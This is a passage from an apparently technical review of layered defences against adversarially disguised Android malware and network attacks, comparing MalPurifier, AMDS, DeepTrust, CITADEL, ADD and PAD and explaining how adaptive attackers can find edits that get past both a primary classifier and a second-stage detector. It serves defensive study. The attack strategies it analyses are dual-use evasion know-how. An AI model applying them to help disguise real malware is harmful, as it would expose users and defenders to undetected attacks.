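Zhou and colleagues designed MalPurifier to remove an app's disguise instead of detecting it. A denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to restore damaged data, rewrites the app's feature list without changing the app file. The primary classifier then labels the rewritten list.

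The autoencoder learns from malware that ranges from unaltered to severely altered. It also learns from benign apps with a few randomly flipped features, so that it doesn't make benign ones look malicious when it restores them. Half of its loss measures how well it recovers the original features, and the other half measures whether the restored app produces the same activity inside the primary classifier as the original.

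MalPurifier rewrites every input, so it can lose existing detections as well as add false alarms. On ordinary data, it reduced the share of malware missed, but benign apps suffered:

| Dataset | Benign apps flagged, before → after | Malware missed, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.51% → 2.55% | 8.07% → 7.05% |
| AndroZoo | 0.32% → 2.30% | 1.22% → 0.59% |

A defender could keep the original alarms by purifying only the accepted apps and flagging any that the classifier then labels malicious. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

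Purification could in principle handle hidden features, which monotone models can't, because the autoencoder can restore a feature that obfuscation removed. Zhou and colleagues tried eight kinds of obfuscation on Drebin malware. MalPurifier detected all of the resulting apps, while the undefended network detected almost none. They obfuscated only malware, so the tests don't show whether MalPurifier would also flag benign apps whose developers obfuscate their code.

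Zhou and colleagues also report that MalPurifier detected at least 90.91% of disguised Drebin malware under each of 17 attacks designed with full knowledge of the system. However, most of these attacks were poor tests of the defence. MalPurifier detected 95.08% of the malware when there was no attack, and 15 of the 17 attacks left that rate unchanged or raised it. In those cases, an attacker could do at least as well by submitting the original malware.

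### AMDS: combining signals to detect network intrusions

These signals aren't specific to apps. Olukola and Rahimi (2026), in *AMDS*, published in March 2026, describe a system that classifies network traffic as benign or as one of six kinds of attack. Six classifiers vote on each traffic record, and the system can then calculate a suspicion score:

score = α × entropy + β × disagreement + γ × distance

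Entropy measures how uncertain the combined prediction is. Disagreement measures how much the six classifiers' probabilities differ, since an alteration that fools one model may not fool another. Distance measures how far the record lies from typical benign traffic. The weights on these three signals add up to 1, and the system learns different weights for different types of alteration. Disagreement gets the most weight for alterations that follow gradients, and distance gets the most for an alteration that shifts every feature slightly.

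AMDS rechecks only some of the inputs that its classifiers accept. If the classifiers are confident and largely agree, the system immediately returns their label, whether benign or malicious. In tests, it labeled 76.5% of records this way. Only the rest got a suspicion score, and 9% of all records went on to a final, more detailed check. An attacker can therefore avoid the suspicion score by getting a confident benign label from most of the classifiers.

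AMDS labelled 84.8% of altered records correctly, compared with 80.9% for the six classifiers alone, but its accuracy on unaltered traffic was lower, at 96.3% compared with their 98.3%. The gain on altered records came from the two types of alteration that don't follow gradients. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 83.8% on records with random noise added to the features, and from 49.1% to 55.2% on records with every feature shifted slightly. Accuracy fell slightly on all five gradient-based types.

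It is also unclear how well the suspicion score works. Olukola and Rahimi report an average AUC of 0.942, meaning an altered record would score higher than a clean one about 94% of the time. They set the threshold to flag 10% of clean records. Yet in a separate test, AMDS flagged only 2.4% of records altered by one standard gradient attack and 1.8% of those altered by another. The early exit may explain part of the gap, because a record that leaves at the first step can't be flagged.

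Olukola and Rahimi also tried two attacks on the full system, and the better one succeeded 4.2% of the time. Neither attack lowered the suspicion score, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would perform against an attacker who can lower it. They caution that testing two attacks doesn't guarantee robustness.

The early exit didn't save time either. AMDS processed 4,989 records a second with it and 6,172 when it ran every check on every record. On that hardware, Olukola and Rahimi could have rechecked all accepted traffic without slowing the system down.

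## Why the two stages must make different mistakes

A second stage improves detection only by catching malware that the primary classifier missed, so it helps little if both models miss the same malware. Suppose two detectors each catch 82% of malware, as Drebin did on the time-ordered data in the ADD experiments. If their misses are independent, the second detector also misses 18% of the malware that the first one missed, so 3.2% of all malware (0.18 × 0.18) gets past both and the pair catches 96.8%.

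Now suppose the second detector copies the first one's verdict on half of all malicious apps and judges the rest independently. It still catches 82% on its own. But among the apps the first detector missed, it misses the half it copies and 18% of the other half, or 59% in total. The share of malicious apps that gets past both rises to 0.18 × 0.59, or 10.6%, and the pair catches only 89.4%.

In general, let m₁ be the first detector's miss rate, s the share of malware on which the second detector copies the first, and m₂ the second detector's miss rate when it judges independently. Then:

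share missed by both = m₁ × [s + (1 − s) × m₂]

FNIR = (1 − s) × (1 − m₂)

| Share copied (s) | FNIR | Caught by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 96.8% |
| 0.25 | 61.5% | 93.1% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 89.4% |
| 0.75 | 20.5% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 0% | 82% |

When the two miss rates are equal, as here, s is also the ordinary statistical correlation between the detectors' misses.

Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, use a similar parameter for a cascade in which a judge model rechecks reports that an attack on a chatbot has succeeded. They calculate that the judge raises the precision of the reports from 14% to 57% if its mistakes are independent of the first scorer's, but doesn't improve it if the judge always repeats them. They conclude that two prompts to the same model amount to one slow detector, and recommend a judge from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or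 a fixed rule.

ADD used a different kind of evidence from the primary classifier when it protected MaMadroid, since the two models read different features.

### Attackers look for shared misses

The formula describes malware that arrives at random, but attackers choose which apps to submit. If two detectors both treat a common advertising library as a sign of a benign app, adding that library to malware lowers both scores. Detectors that make different mistakes on ordinary malware may therefore still both miss the disguised version.

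Attackers can also make many attempts. If each edited version of an app had an independent 3.2% chance of passing both detectors, an attacker who tried 100 versions would have about a 96% chance of getting at least one through.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, note a common argument that adding a second defence is useless against a systematic attack unless it differs from the first. They argue that the probability models engineers use for unreliable equipment also apply to security, including the question of how independent the layers of defence are.

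A recent Android experiment fits the argument. In *Rapid degradation of linear Android Malware detection under white-box feature-space perturbations*, Irawan and Atmajaya (2026) attacked two logistic regression models and a simple combination of them, using about 100,000 apps. The attack cut F1 by 68% to 84%, and combining the models helped only marginally. Both models learned one weight per feature from the same data, so they probably had similar weaknesses.

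### The competition that DeepTrust won

In *DeepTrust* (October 2025), Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà trained two neural networks differently so that they would make different mistakes. They theorize that an attacker will struggle to fool both networks at once if each has learned a different internal representation of an app.

DeepTrust won the feature-space track of an Android malware competition at the 2025 IEEE SaTML conference. Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, describe the aim as evaluating detectors that serve as a first line of defence. The rules for this track come from ELSA, the EU research project behind the competition:

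- Entrants train on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019. They test on 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to mid-2022.
- The detector can use only Drebin's features. Allowlists, blocklists and malware signatures are forbidden.
- It can wrongly flag at most 1% of the benign apps.
- It must return a malware score as well as a label.
- Entrants run the organisers' attack code on their own detector.

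The attack uses a genetic algorithm to change up to 25, 50 or 100 features of each malicious app, and the detector that catches the most malware with up to 100 changes wins. The algorithm starts with candidate sets of changes, many taken from benign apps. In each round it favours the sets that give the lowest malware score, combines them, and replaces some changes at random. It stops when the detector accepts the app or the rounds run out. The attack can add but not remove some types of feature, but it only edits feature lists and never builds an app.

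An app counts as malicious if at least ten antivirus engines flag it and benign if none do. The organisers leave out apps flagged by one to nine engines, which makes the task easier than real detection.

### Two networks and an anomaly detector

DeepTrust's two networks have the same architecture. Adversarial training for both uses the features to which the network is most sensitive, but with different intensity:

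- SAdvNet is the more robust network. Training reuses each batch of apps ten times, refining the disguises each time, and can change up to 100 features. It also uses label smoothing, which replaces each label with the average of the true label and a random forest's prediction. If the forest gives a malicious app a probability of 0.7, the network learns from the label 0.85 instead of 1.
- wAdvNet gets weaker training, with two uses of each batch, up to 75 changed features and no label smoothing. It is easier to fool but raises fewer false alarms.

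Call SAdvNet's score f₁ and wAdvNet's score f₂. An isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector, also produces a number a from wAdvNet's internal activity. DeepTrust then works as follows:

1. If f₁ is at least 0.78, return f₁.
2. Otherwise, return f₂ if f₂ is at least 0.5, or if a is at least 0.5.
3. Otherwise, return f₁.

An app is malicious if the returned score is at least 0.5. Working through the cases reduces the procedure to one rule:

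malicious if f₁ ≥ 0.78, or f₂ ≥ 0.5, or (f₁ ≥ 0.5 and a < 0.5)

The rule makes sense only if a high value of *a* means that the app looks normal. Otherwise, DeepTrust would accept strange apps based on wAdvNet's output alone and apply the stricter test to ordinary ones. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe *a* as an anomaly detector, which suggests that high values mean anomalous, but a widely used implementation of the isolation forest returns +1 for normal inputs and −1 for anomalies, which would fit the rule.

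In effect, the anomaly detector only sets SAdvNet's threshold. An app that wAdvNet accepts must score below 0.78 on SAdvNet if the detector classifies it as normal, and below 0.5 otherwise.

DeepTrust therefore gives the same labels as a second-stage design in which wAdvNet is the primary classifier and SAdvNet rechecks the apps wAdvNet accepts. On the competition's unaltered test apps, wAdvNet alone raised 22 false alarms and missed 306 malicious apps. The full system raised 27 more false alarms and caught 35 of the missed apps, which gives a TNIR of 0.54% and an FNIR of 11.4%.

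### DeepTrust's results

The table gives the share of malware that each detector caught as the attack changed more features.

| Detector | Benign apps flagged | No changes | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% |
| Drebin | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| wAdvNet alone | 0.44% | 75.5% | 17.0% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
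| SAdvNet alone | 1.70% | 80.2% | 47.0% | 26.6% | 12.4% |

SecSVM, a version of Drebin that spreads its weights more evenly across features, came second. At 100 changes, DeepTrust caught 3.7 times as much malware as SecSVM, although it still missed four apps in five.

Only four entries qualified besides DeepTrust: Drebin, SecSVM and two other methods. One or more of the organisers had co-written the papers behind SecSVM and those two other methods. DeepTrust only just qualified, with 49 false alarms against a limit of 50. Entrants had the benign test apps and could adjust their thresholds until they met the limit, so the false-alarm rate on new apps might be above 1%.

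SAdvNet accounts for much of DeepTrust's success. On its own, it caught more malware than the full system, both on unchanged malware and on malware with 25 changes, but its 85 false alarms would have disqualified it. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't report a test with SAdvNet's threshold raised enough to meet the false-alarm limit, which would have shown how much the rest of DeepTrust adds.

Combining the networks does seem to help when the attack can make 100 changes. Against each network by itself, the attack failed to disguise 155 apps from SAdvNet and 54 from wAdvNet. Even if those groups didn't overlap, they would total 209 apps, but DeepTrust caught 249. So at least 40 apps got past each network separately but not past the combination. For each of those apps, either no permitted set of changes fooled both networks, or the attack failed to find one.

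### Testing the diversity claim

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran a simpler experiment to test whether diversity helps. They trained a plain network and paired it with each of four others that had the same architecture and starting weights. Two of the four were trained with label smoothing and two with adversarial training.

The cascade returns f₁ if it is at least 0.75, then f₂ if that is at least 0.5, and otherwise f₁ again. With a final threshold of 0.5, this reduces to:

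malicious if f₁ ≥ 0.5 or f₂ ≥ 0.5

The middle threshold of 0.75 has no effect on the label. It affects only which network's score the attacker sees.

According to the printed figures, the best cascade caught 40.1% of malware at 25 changes, while its stronger member alone caught 31.4%. The cascade also correctly accepted fewer benign apps, 98.3% compared with 98.9%. Another pairing caught 37.1%, slightly less than the 37.7% its stronger member caught alone.

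These results contain an error. Under the rule, a cascade's false positive rate on unaltered apps can't be lower than either member's rate or higher than the sum of the two. But the best cascade has a printed rate of 1.66%, while its members' rates of 1.06% and 0.38% add up to only 1.44%. The other cascade has a printed rate of 1.20%, which is lower than the 1.56% of one of its members.

All the figures become possible if two rows have changed places, either the two cascades or the two adversarially trained networks. Both corrections match the same results with each other:

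| Network paired with the plain one | Benign apps flagged, alone → cascade | Caught at 25 changes, alone → cascade | Caught at 100 changes, alone → cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light label smoothing | 0.46% → 0.56% | 20.6% → 23.4% | 5.8% → 6.6% |
| Heavier label smoothing | 0.78% → 0.88% | 16.4% → 22.2% | 6.6% → 7.2% |
| Adversarial, fewer false alarms | 1.06% → 1.20% | 31.4% → 37.1% | 10.0% → 10.4% |
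| Adversarial, more false alarms | 1.56% → 1.66% | 37.7% → 40.1% | 9.6% → 10.6% |

The plain network alone caught 15.3% at 25 changes and 5.2% at 100. Every cascade therefore caught more than either of its members alone, but raised five to seven extra false alarms among 5,000 benign apps. The gains were 2 to 6 percentage points at 25 changes and at most 1 point at 100.

The evidence that diversity caused these gains is weaker. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues measured diversity by how closely each network's scores on ordinary apps correlated with the plain network's. The correlations were 0.97 and 0.93 for the smoothed networks, and 0.82 and 0.87 for the adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks were also much more robust on their own, and at 25 changes the four cascades rank in the same order as their stronger members. The best cascade may have performed best simply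 because it had the strongest member. Depending on which rows changed places, that cascade was either the most or the second most diverse pair.

Correlation between scores is also an indirect measure of whether two networks make the same mistakes. They can give similar scores to thousands of easy apps and still differ on the few that one of them misses. A more useful measure would be the share of apps disguised to evade one network that the other still catches.

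### Cascades against averages

Averaging the two networks' scores worked badly in the same experiment. At 25 changes, each of the four averages caught less malware than the stronger of its two networks alone, with detection rates between 14.7% and 21.7%. Averaging lets a very low score from one network cancel a high score from the other.

The comparison is slightly unfair to averaging, because the averages flagged 0.38% to 0.52% of benign apps, while the cascades flagged 0.56% to 1.66%. Lowering the threshold on the averages would have caught more malware, and these results don't show how much of the gap would remain at an equal false positive rate.

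Combining many models doesn't solve the problem by itself. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, caught 73.4% of unaltered malware in the competition tests but only 0.2% at 25 changes.

### When the score jumps between networks

The competition's attack tries to lower the score that the detector returns. DeepTrust's score can rise even when an edit has made the app look more benign to both networks, because the edit may change which network's score DeepTrust returns. In this invented example, the app looks anomalous throughout:

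| Version | SAdvNet (f₁) | wAdvNet (f₂) | Returned score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | Malicious |
| After edit 1 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.94 | Malicious |
| After edit 2 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.52 | Malicious |
| After edit 3 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.72 | Malicious |
| After edit 4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.49 | Benign |

Every edit lowers both networks' scores, but the returned score rises after edits 1 and 3. A search that keeps the versions with the lowest returned scores may discard the versions those two edits produce, and so never reach the version that DeepTrust accepts.

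Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues count this unpredictability as a strength. It slows down an attacker who relies on the returned score, but it doesn't remove any of the disguises that would work. An attacker who trained substitute copies of the two networks could follow each copy's score separately. Protection from a confusing score is therefore false robustness, since it depends on the attacker using a poor search method. A smaller benign region is a more lasting obstacle, because any attacker has to find an app that both networks accept.

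A simple experiment could show whether the gain in detection comes from the smaller benign region or from jumps in the score, where it rises even though both networks' scores fall. Returning the larger of f₁ and f₂ would remove these jumps and leave every label unchanged. If the attack did no better against this version, the gain would probably come from the smaller benign region. If detection dropped to the level of the stronger network alone, the jumps would be responsible. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues don't report such a test.

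Results on real app files give another reason to check. In the competition's problem-space track, where DeepTrust was not an official entrant, the attack edited the files themselves and again looked for the lowest score. DeepTrust's detection rate fell only from 78.3% to 77.7%, or eight apps, while SecSVM's fell from 75.4% to 11.7%. In the feature-space track, 25 changes had cut SecSVM's rate to a similar 15.0%, but had also cut DeepTrust's to 43.3%. The edits available for real files may not affect the features DeepTrust relies on most. But the result would be the same if the jumps had kept the search from finding lower scores.

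### CITADEL's gradients

*CITADEL* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, June 2026) measures more directly how two stages interact, in a system that detects radio jamming in factory Wi-Fi networks. A tiny neural network on each sensor flags suspicious stretches of signal. A larger system on a nearby computer then examines the flagged stretches, using a classifier and the average of three anomaly scores. Without an adversarial attack, CITADEL detected all jamming of the types it had trained on and 97.1% of jamming of 15 new types, with a false positive rate of 0.4%.

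Combining anomaly scores that make different mistakes can help on ordinary data. The best of the three scores caught 94.1% of the new jamming by itself, and the other two caught 57.2% and 8.4%. Together they caught 97.1%, missing roughly half as much as the best score alone.

Bouferroum and colleagues say that the gradients of the two stages point in opposing directions, so that an attacker can't evade both. The usual way to compare two gradients is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. CITADEL's average was 0.007, with a standard deviation of 0.058. The gradients are therefore unrelated, not opposed. (The paper prints exactly the same two figures for a different pair of gradients, both within the second stage, so one set may be a copying error.)

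If the two stages' gradients pointed in opposite directions, progress against one stage would undo progress against the other. When the gradients are at right angles, an attacker can make progress against both by stepping halfway between them. To a first approximation, this step makes 71% as much progress against each stage as a step of the same length aimed at that stage alone. Evading both stages therefore takes larger changes to the input than evading one, but the geometry doesn't rule it out.

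An attacker needs to evade only the first stage of CITADEL, because the second examines only what the first has flagged. With the largest alterations permitted, the Magmaw attack, which learns its alterations from substitute models, got 57.9% of one type of jamming past CITADEL this way.

Bouferroum and colleagues don't count this as a security breach. They argue that jamming that the first stage misses is either too weak to harm the connection or will be flagged once it is strong enough to do harm. But they applied the alterations only to recorded measurements, so they couldn't check whether the disguised jamming still disrupted the network.

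Having more information didn't always help the attacker. An attack that had full knowledge of both stages and followed their gradients never evaded the complete system. Neither did HopSkipJump, which uses only whether the system raises an alarm. But Square Attack, which uses only the system's score, evaded it 4.4% of the time on a type of jamming that CITADEL always caught when the jamming was unaltered. Bouferroum and colleagues explain that the gradient attack has to reconcile two unrelated directions, whereas Square Attack can concentrate on the first stage. That may be right, but an attacker with full knowledge could also run Square Attack or Magmaw. The gradient attack's success rate of zero therefore reflects a weak search and is little evidence of how many successful disguises exist.

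CITADEL would be harder to evade if the second stage examined every stretch of signal. In tests without adversarial alterations, sending everything to the second stage changed the detection of new jamming by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the first stage mainly saves computing. Under the Magmaw attack, the second stage missed at most 4.7% of the familiar types of jamming, but 18.5% of one new type. The complete check takes 14.2 milliseconds and each sensor produces a new reading every 250 milliseconds, so one computer could fully check about 17 sensors, more than the five in the test system.

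## Attackers who know about the second stage

ADD's main results come from oblivious attacks, which target only the primary classifier. An adaptive attacker knows about the second stage and looks for a modified malicious input that both models accept as benign. This is harder, but how much harder depends on which edits the attacker can make.

### A search with two conditions

Let x be the feature list of a piece of malware and x′ the list after the attacker's edits. The primary classifier f labels the app, and the second stage gives it a score g, which the defender compares with a threshold τ. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi write the adaptive attacker's task as a search for the smallest change that meets two conditions:

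minimise the number of features that differ between x and x′

subject to f(x′) = benign and g(x′) ≤ τ

The edited list must also stay within any limits on each feature. An oblivious attacker solves the same problem without the condition on g. Tests with oblivious attacks therefore measure how often an easy evasion of the primary classifier also happens to pass the second stage.

With thousands of features, nobody can check every possible list. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi replace the two conditions with a single quantity to minimise:

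primary shortfall + C × second-stage shortfall + share of features changed

Each shortfall measures how far a score is from the accepted side of its threshold, and the weight C sets how much the second stage counts relative to the primary. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi limit how low each shortfall can go, so a very benign score from one model can't make up for a suspicious score from the other.

A toy example shows what a second stage can and can't do. Suppose a piece of malware has a primary score of 5 and a mismatch score of 2. The primary classifier accepts anything with a primary score of 0 or below, and the second stage flags anything with a mismatch score above 4. Edit A lowers the primary score by 3 but raises the mismatch score by 2. Edit B lowers the primary score by 1 and leaves the mismatch score unchanged. The attacker can repeat either edit.

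| Edits | Primary score | Mismatch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | Primary flags it |
| A, A | −1 | 6 | Second stage flags it |
| A, B, B | 0 | 4 | Accepted |
| B, B, B, B, B | 0 | 2 | Accepted |

An oblivious attacker who wants to make the fewest edits uses A twice, since no other pair of edits gets past the primary classifier. The second stage catches this every time, so a test with oblivious attacks would give it an NDASR of 100%. An adaptive attacker gets through with one A and two Bs, so the second stage has only raised the number of edits an attack needs from two to three.

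Small changes to the example make the second stage much more or less effective. If the attacker could use edit B only once, no combination would pass both models. If the defender lowered the mismatch threshold from 4 to 3, the attacker would need five B edits, but the second stage would flag more benign apps. If the defender raised it to 6, two A edits would again be enough.

How much a second stage helps therefore depends on how many edits like B are available, which make an app look more benign to the primary classifier without making it look odd to the second stage. ADD's second premise, that the most effective edits tend to clash with the rest of the app, is about edits like A. There may still be many weaker edits that fit in well.

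### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers, all meant to spot images altered slightly to fool a neural network. Attackers who knew how each detector worked could get past all ten.

Carlini and Wagner measured how much an attack changed an image by the straight-line distance between the pixel values of the original and altered images. Two of the detectors used a neural network trained on altered images. On handwritten digits, each caught at least 98% of oblivious attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 with no detector to 2.26 against one and 2.31 against the other. As in the toy case, detectors that caught nearly all oblivious attacks forced adaptive attackers to make only slightly larger changes.

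Overall, detectors that used a second network were the least effective of the ten. Carlini and Wagner find this unsurprising, because an image that can fool one network can plausibly fool two.

The detector that held up best switched off random parts of the network and flagged an image if the network's answers varied. Attackers had to change small colour photographs about five times as much to get past it, although people still couldn't see the difference. It caught 60% of the altered images in Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the failure to their own objective, because its terms differed so much in scale that the search worked badly. With a better objective, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have concluded that the detector stops most adaptive attacks.

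Keeping the detector's settings secret gave little protection in one test. The attacker knew the type of detector and trained a copy on different data. Images that fooled the copy also fooled the real system 98% of the time, and needed only 4% more change than the same attack on an unprotected network.

Malware writers must keep their programs working, and ADD relies on this constraint, which image attackers don't face. The 2017 results therefore don't prove that ADD would fail, but they show how strong an adaptive attack must be before its failure is evidence that a detector works.

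### ADD's two adaptive tests

He, Cavallaro and Ji accept that a defence should work against attackers who know about it, and they tested ADD against two adaptive attacks. Both attacks used AdvDroidZero with ten queries and started from a random sample of 100 malicious apps, and ADD was at its 5% setting.

In the combined-verdict test, the attacker treated the primary classifier and ADD as one system and used their combined verdict to choose the next edit. In the best-of-ten test, the attacker had separate access to the two models. AdvDroidZero made ten disguised variants of each app, and the attacker submitted the one with the lowest incompatibility score.

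| Data split | Primary classifier | Success, combined verdict | Success, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered | Drebin | 1.37% | 0% |
| Time-ordered | Drebin-DL | 4.40% | 3.37% |
| Time-ordered | APIGraph | 6.00% | 15.00% |
| Time-ordered | MaMadroid | 11.48% | 12.00% |
| Random | Drebin | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| Random | Drebin-DL | 2.20% | 1.06% |
| Random | APIGraph | 0% | 4.00% |
| Random | MaMadroid | 2.56% | 3.00% |

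He, Cavallaro and Ji conclude that adaptive attackers face the same trade-off as those unaware of the second stage, because the edits that best fool the classifier still clash with the rest of the app. The low success rates are encouraging, but the attacks were weak in several ways.

The samples were small. Some of the percentages imply fewer than 100 apps, since 1.37% matches one app in 73 and 11.48% matches seven in 61. Seven successes in 61 attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 22%. Even zero successes in 100 attempts doesn't rule out an attack that sometimes works, because an attack with a true success rate of 3% would produce that result in about one test in 20.

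Knowing about ADD also seems to have helped the attacker very little. Against Drebin on time-ordered data, the oblivious attack got about 3.6% of apps past both models, while the combined-verdict attack got 1.37% past them. The difference could be due to chance. But an attacker who knows about ADD can still run the oblivious attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well.

One likely reason is that the combined output is a poor guide for the attacker's search. When an edit gets an app past the primary classifier and ADD then flags it, the verdict is "malicious" both before and after the edit, so the attacker can't tell that the edit fooled the primary. If the system also returns a score, that score may mislead the search, as DeepTrust's can. This hinders an attacker who can only submit apps, but not one who has copies of both models.

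AdvDroidZero may also be a weak search method under these conditions. *REPLICANT* compares several attacks that use the same set of edits, get only a label from the target and have 20 queries per app. Across all its settings, AdvDroidZero succeeded 61.5% of the time, compared with 59.4% for choosing edits at random and 78.8% for an attack trained on other detectors. None of the targets had a second stage, but the comparison shows that a better search can succeed more often with the same edits. ADD's tests also allowed only ten queries per app.

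The best-of-ten attack used ADD's score only to choose among finished variants. AdvDroidZero made each variant to fool the primary classifier, without trying to lower its incompatibility score. In the toy case, such an attacker might produce ten variants that all use edit A twice, and even the best would have a mismatch of 6.

In the main experiment, about 5.7% of the apps that AdvDroidZero got past the time-ordered Drebin model also got past ADD. If each of ten variants of an app had an independent 5.7% chance of passing, at least one variant would pass for about 44% of apps. In this test, that happened for none of them. Either variants of the same app tend to fail together, or the apps in this test were unusually easy for ADD to catch.

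The second explanation is plausible because He, Cavallaro and Ji ran the best-of-ten test only on malware that ADD flagged before it was disguised. The attacker therefore had to lower an incompatibility score that started above the threshold. The malware in the toy case starts with a mismatch of 2, well under the threshold, so this test would have excluded it. A real attacker who could check whether ADD flags an app would choose malware like that first.

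Both tests used the 5% setting. The 1% setting would probably stop fewer adaptive attacks, as it did with oblivious ones, but He, Cavallaro and Ji report no adaptive results for it. Their tests show that an attacker can't easily beat ADD by running an existing tool a few more times, but they provide little evidence about an attacker who tries to get a low score from both models at once.

### When the attacker knows both models

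Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested that kind of attacker in May 2025, though not against ADD. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the primary classifier and the second stage, including the trained weights. Their search minimised the combined objective described above in up to 10,000 steps per app. They set each second stage to flag the most suspicious 5% of validation apps, comparable to ADD's 5% setting.

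The table gives attack success rates when flagged apps count as malicious. Three of the models had no second stage: an undefended network (DNN) and two that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi hardened by adversarial training (AT-rFGSM and AT-MaxMA).

| Defence | Oblivious, no limit | Adaptive, up to 10 changes | Adaptive, up to 50 changes | Adaptive, no limit | Median changes, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
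| DNN | – | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| KDE | 91.75% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DLA | 94.17% | 91.20% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| DNN+ | 61.37% | 97.45% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| ICNN | 97.91% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 4 |
| PAD-SMA | 3.32% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 13 |
| AT-rFGSM | – | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 10 |
| AT-MaxMA | – | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 30 |

KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN added almost no protection against an adaptive attacker. The median attack changed four features whether or not one of these detectors was in place. KDE, DLA and ICNN had already failed against oblivious attacks, probably because the attacks changed so few features. DNN+ caught about 39% of oblivious attacks, but adaptive attackers evaded it too.

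PAD-SMA, the hardened version of PAD, was much harder to evade. Its two models resemble the pair in the ICNN row, but Li and colleagues trained both against attacks. In the oblivious attacks, every disguised app got past the malware detector, so the second stage provided all of the protection. The median successful attack changed two features when it was oblivious and 13 when it was adaptive. This comparison is rough, because the figure of two may describe only the few apps that passed both models, but it suggests that a second stage can force attackers to change considerably more features if it is trained against attacks.

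PAD's strength is greatly overstated by its result against oblivious attacks. It let through only 3.32% of those, compared with 94.56% of adaptive attacks when there was no limit on changes. AT-MaxMA, a single hardened network with no second stage, resisted adaptive attacks better at limits of 10 and 50 changes, and PAD did slightly better only with no limit. AT-MaxMA also raised slightly fewer false alarms at these settings, flagging 9.61% of benign apps compared with PAD's 10.43%. A defender willing to replace the primary classifier may therefore gain more from hardening it than from adding PAD's second stage.

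PAD's earlier results had looked much better. Its creators tested 15 attacks that follow gradients, with no limit on changes, and none succeeded more than 16.55% of the time. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran seven attacks on PAD themselves, with these results:

| Attack on PAD-SMA | Success, no limit on changes |
|---|---|
| CW | 36.82% |
| Mimicry | 67.20% |
| PGD, three versions | 69.14–79.90% |
| σ-zero | 79.64% |
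| σ-binary (their own) | 94.56% |

Each row used a different search against the same defence. CW, an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed for images, did worst because it makes many tiny adjustments that only just cross the decision boundary. Drebin's features can only be 0 or 1, so the adjustments have to be rounded, which often undoes the attack. A defender who had tested only CW would have concluded that PAD stopped nearly two-thirds of adaptive attacks. Even 94.56% is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since a better search might disguise some of the remaining apps.

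### Would the disguised apps work?

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack edits feature lists. They never built any apps, and some of the changes may be impossible to make in a working one. An attacker can usually add a feature by adding some code or a line in the manifest, but removing one may break something the malware needs. ADD's sorting experiment treated only 226 of Drebin's 10,000 features as changeable. If a four-feature attack relies on changing even one feature outside that group, the attacker may have to change more features instead, or may have no workable attack.

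When Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues tested DeepTrust, editing real files reduced its detection rate far less than changing feature lists did, although the two attacks also differed in other ways.

Attackers restricted to real edits can still evade detection. Herzog and colleagues point out that the code-transplant attack by Pierazzi and colleagues produced an evasive version of every malware sample in all four configurations tested. The attack only adds material, so it never has to remove a feature.

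*DroidBreaker* gives evidence for both sides. It found that AdvDroidZero often produces broken apps. Earlier researchers had overlooked such failures because they usually checked only that an app installed and started, whereas malicious behaviour often runs in the background. DroidBreaker runs the original and edited apps on a physical phone and compares their calls to Android functions. Even with this stricter check, its attack evaded four detectors at high rates with few queries and roughly halved the number of commercial scanners on VirusTotal that flagged the apps. These tests did not include a second stage like ADD, but they show that working apps can evade detectors with small edits.

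*DroidBreaker* also found that an attacker can predict which Drebin features a real edit will change, which earlier researchers had thought generally infeasible. The attacker can then search feature lists quickly while considering only real edits, which makes the objection to feature-space attacks less reassuring.

These results raise a doubt about ADD, which may owe some of its success to the side-effect features that AdvDroidZero adds. AdvDroidZero inserts whole components from other apps, and these bring many such features with them. An attack that makes smaller edits would add fewer of them for ADD to detect.

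Jafari and Shameli-Sendi searched thoroughly for ways past both models but didn't build apps, while He, Cavallaro and Ji used real apps but barely searched for a low second score. A decisive test of ADD would search against both scores using only edits that leave the malware working.

### Detection as a form of classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that the gap in difficulty between detecting altered inputs and classifying them correctly is smaller than it seems. Many researchers had turned to detection because they thought it was easier.

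Tramèr considers a detector that outputs either a label or "not sure". The detector is robust for an input at distance ε if it labels the unaltered input correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, outputs either the correct label or "not sure". Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no "not sure" option, that is equally robust at distance ε/2.

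Suppose the detector is robust to four feature changes, and someone wants to classify an app that is two changes away from the original malware:

1. Run the detector on the app. If it gives a label, use that label.
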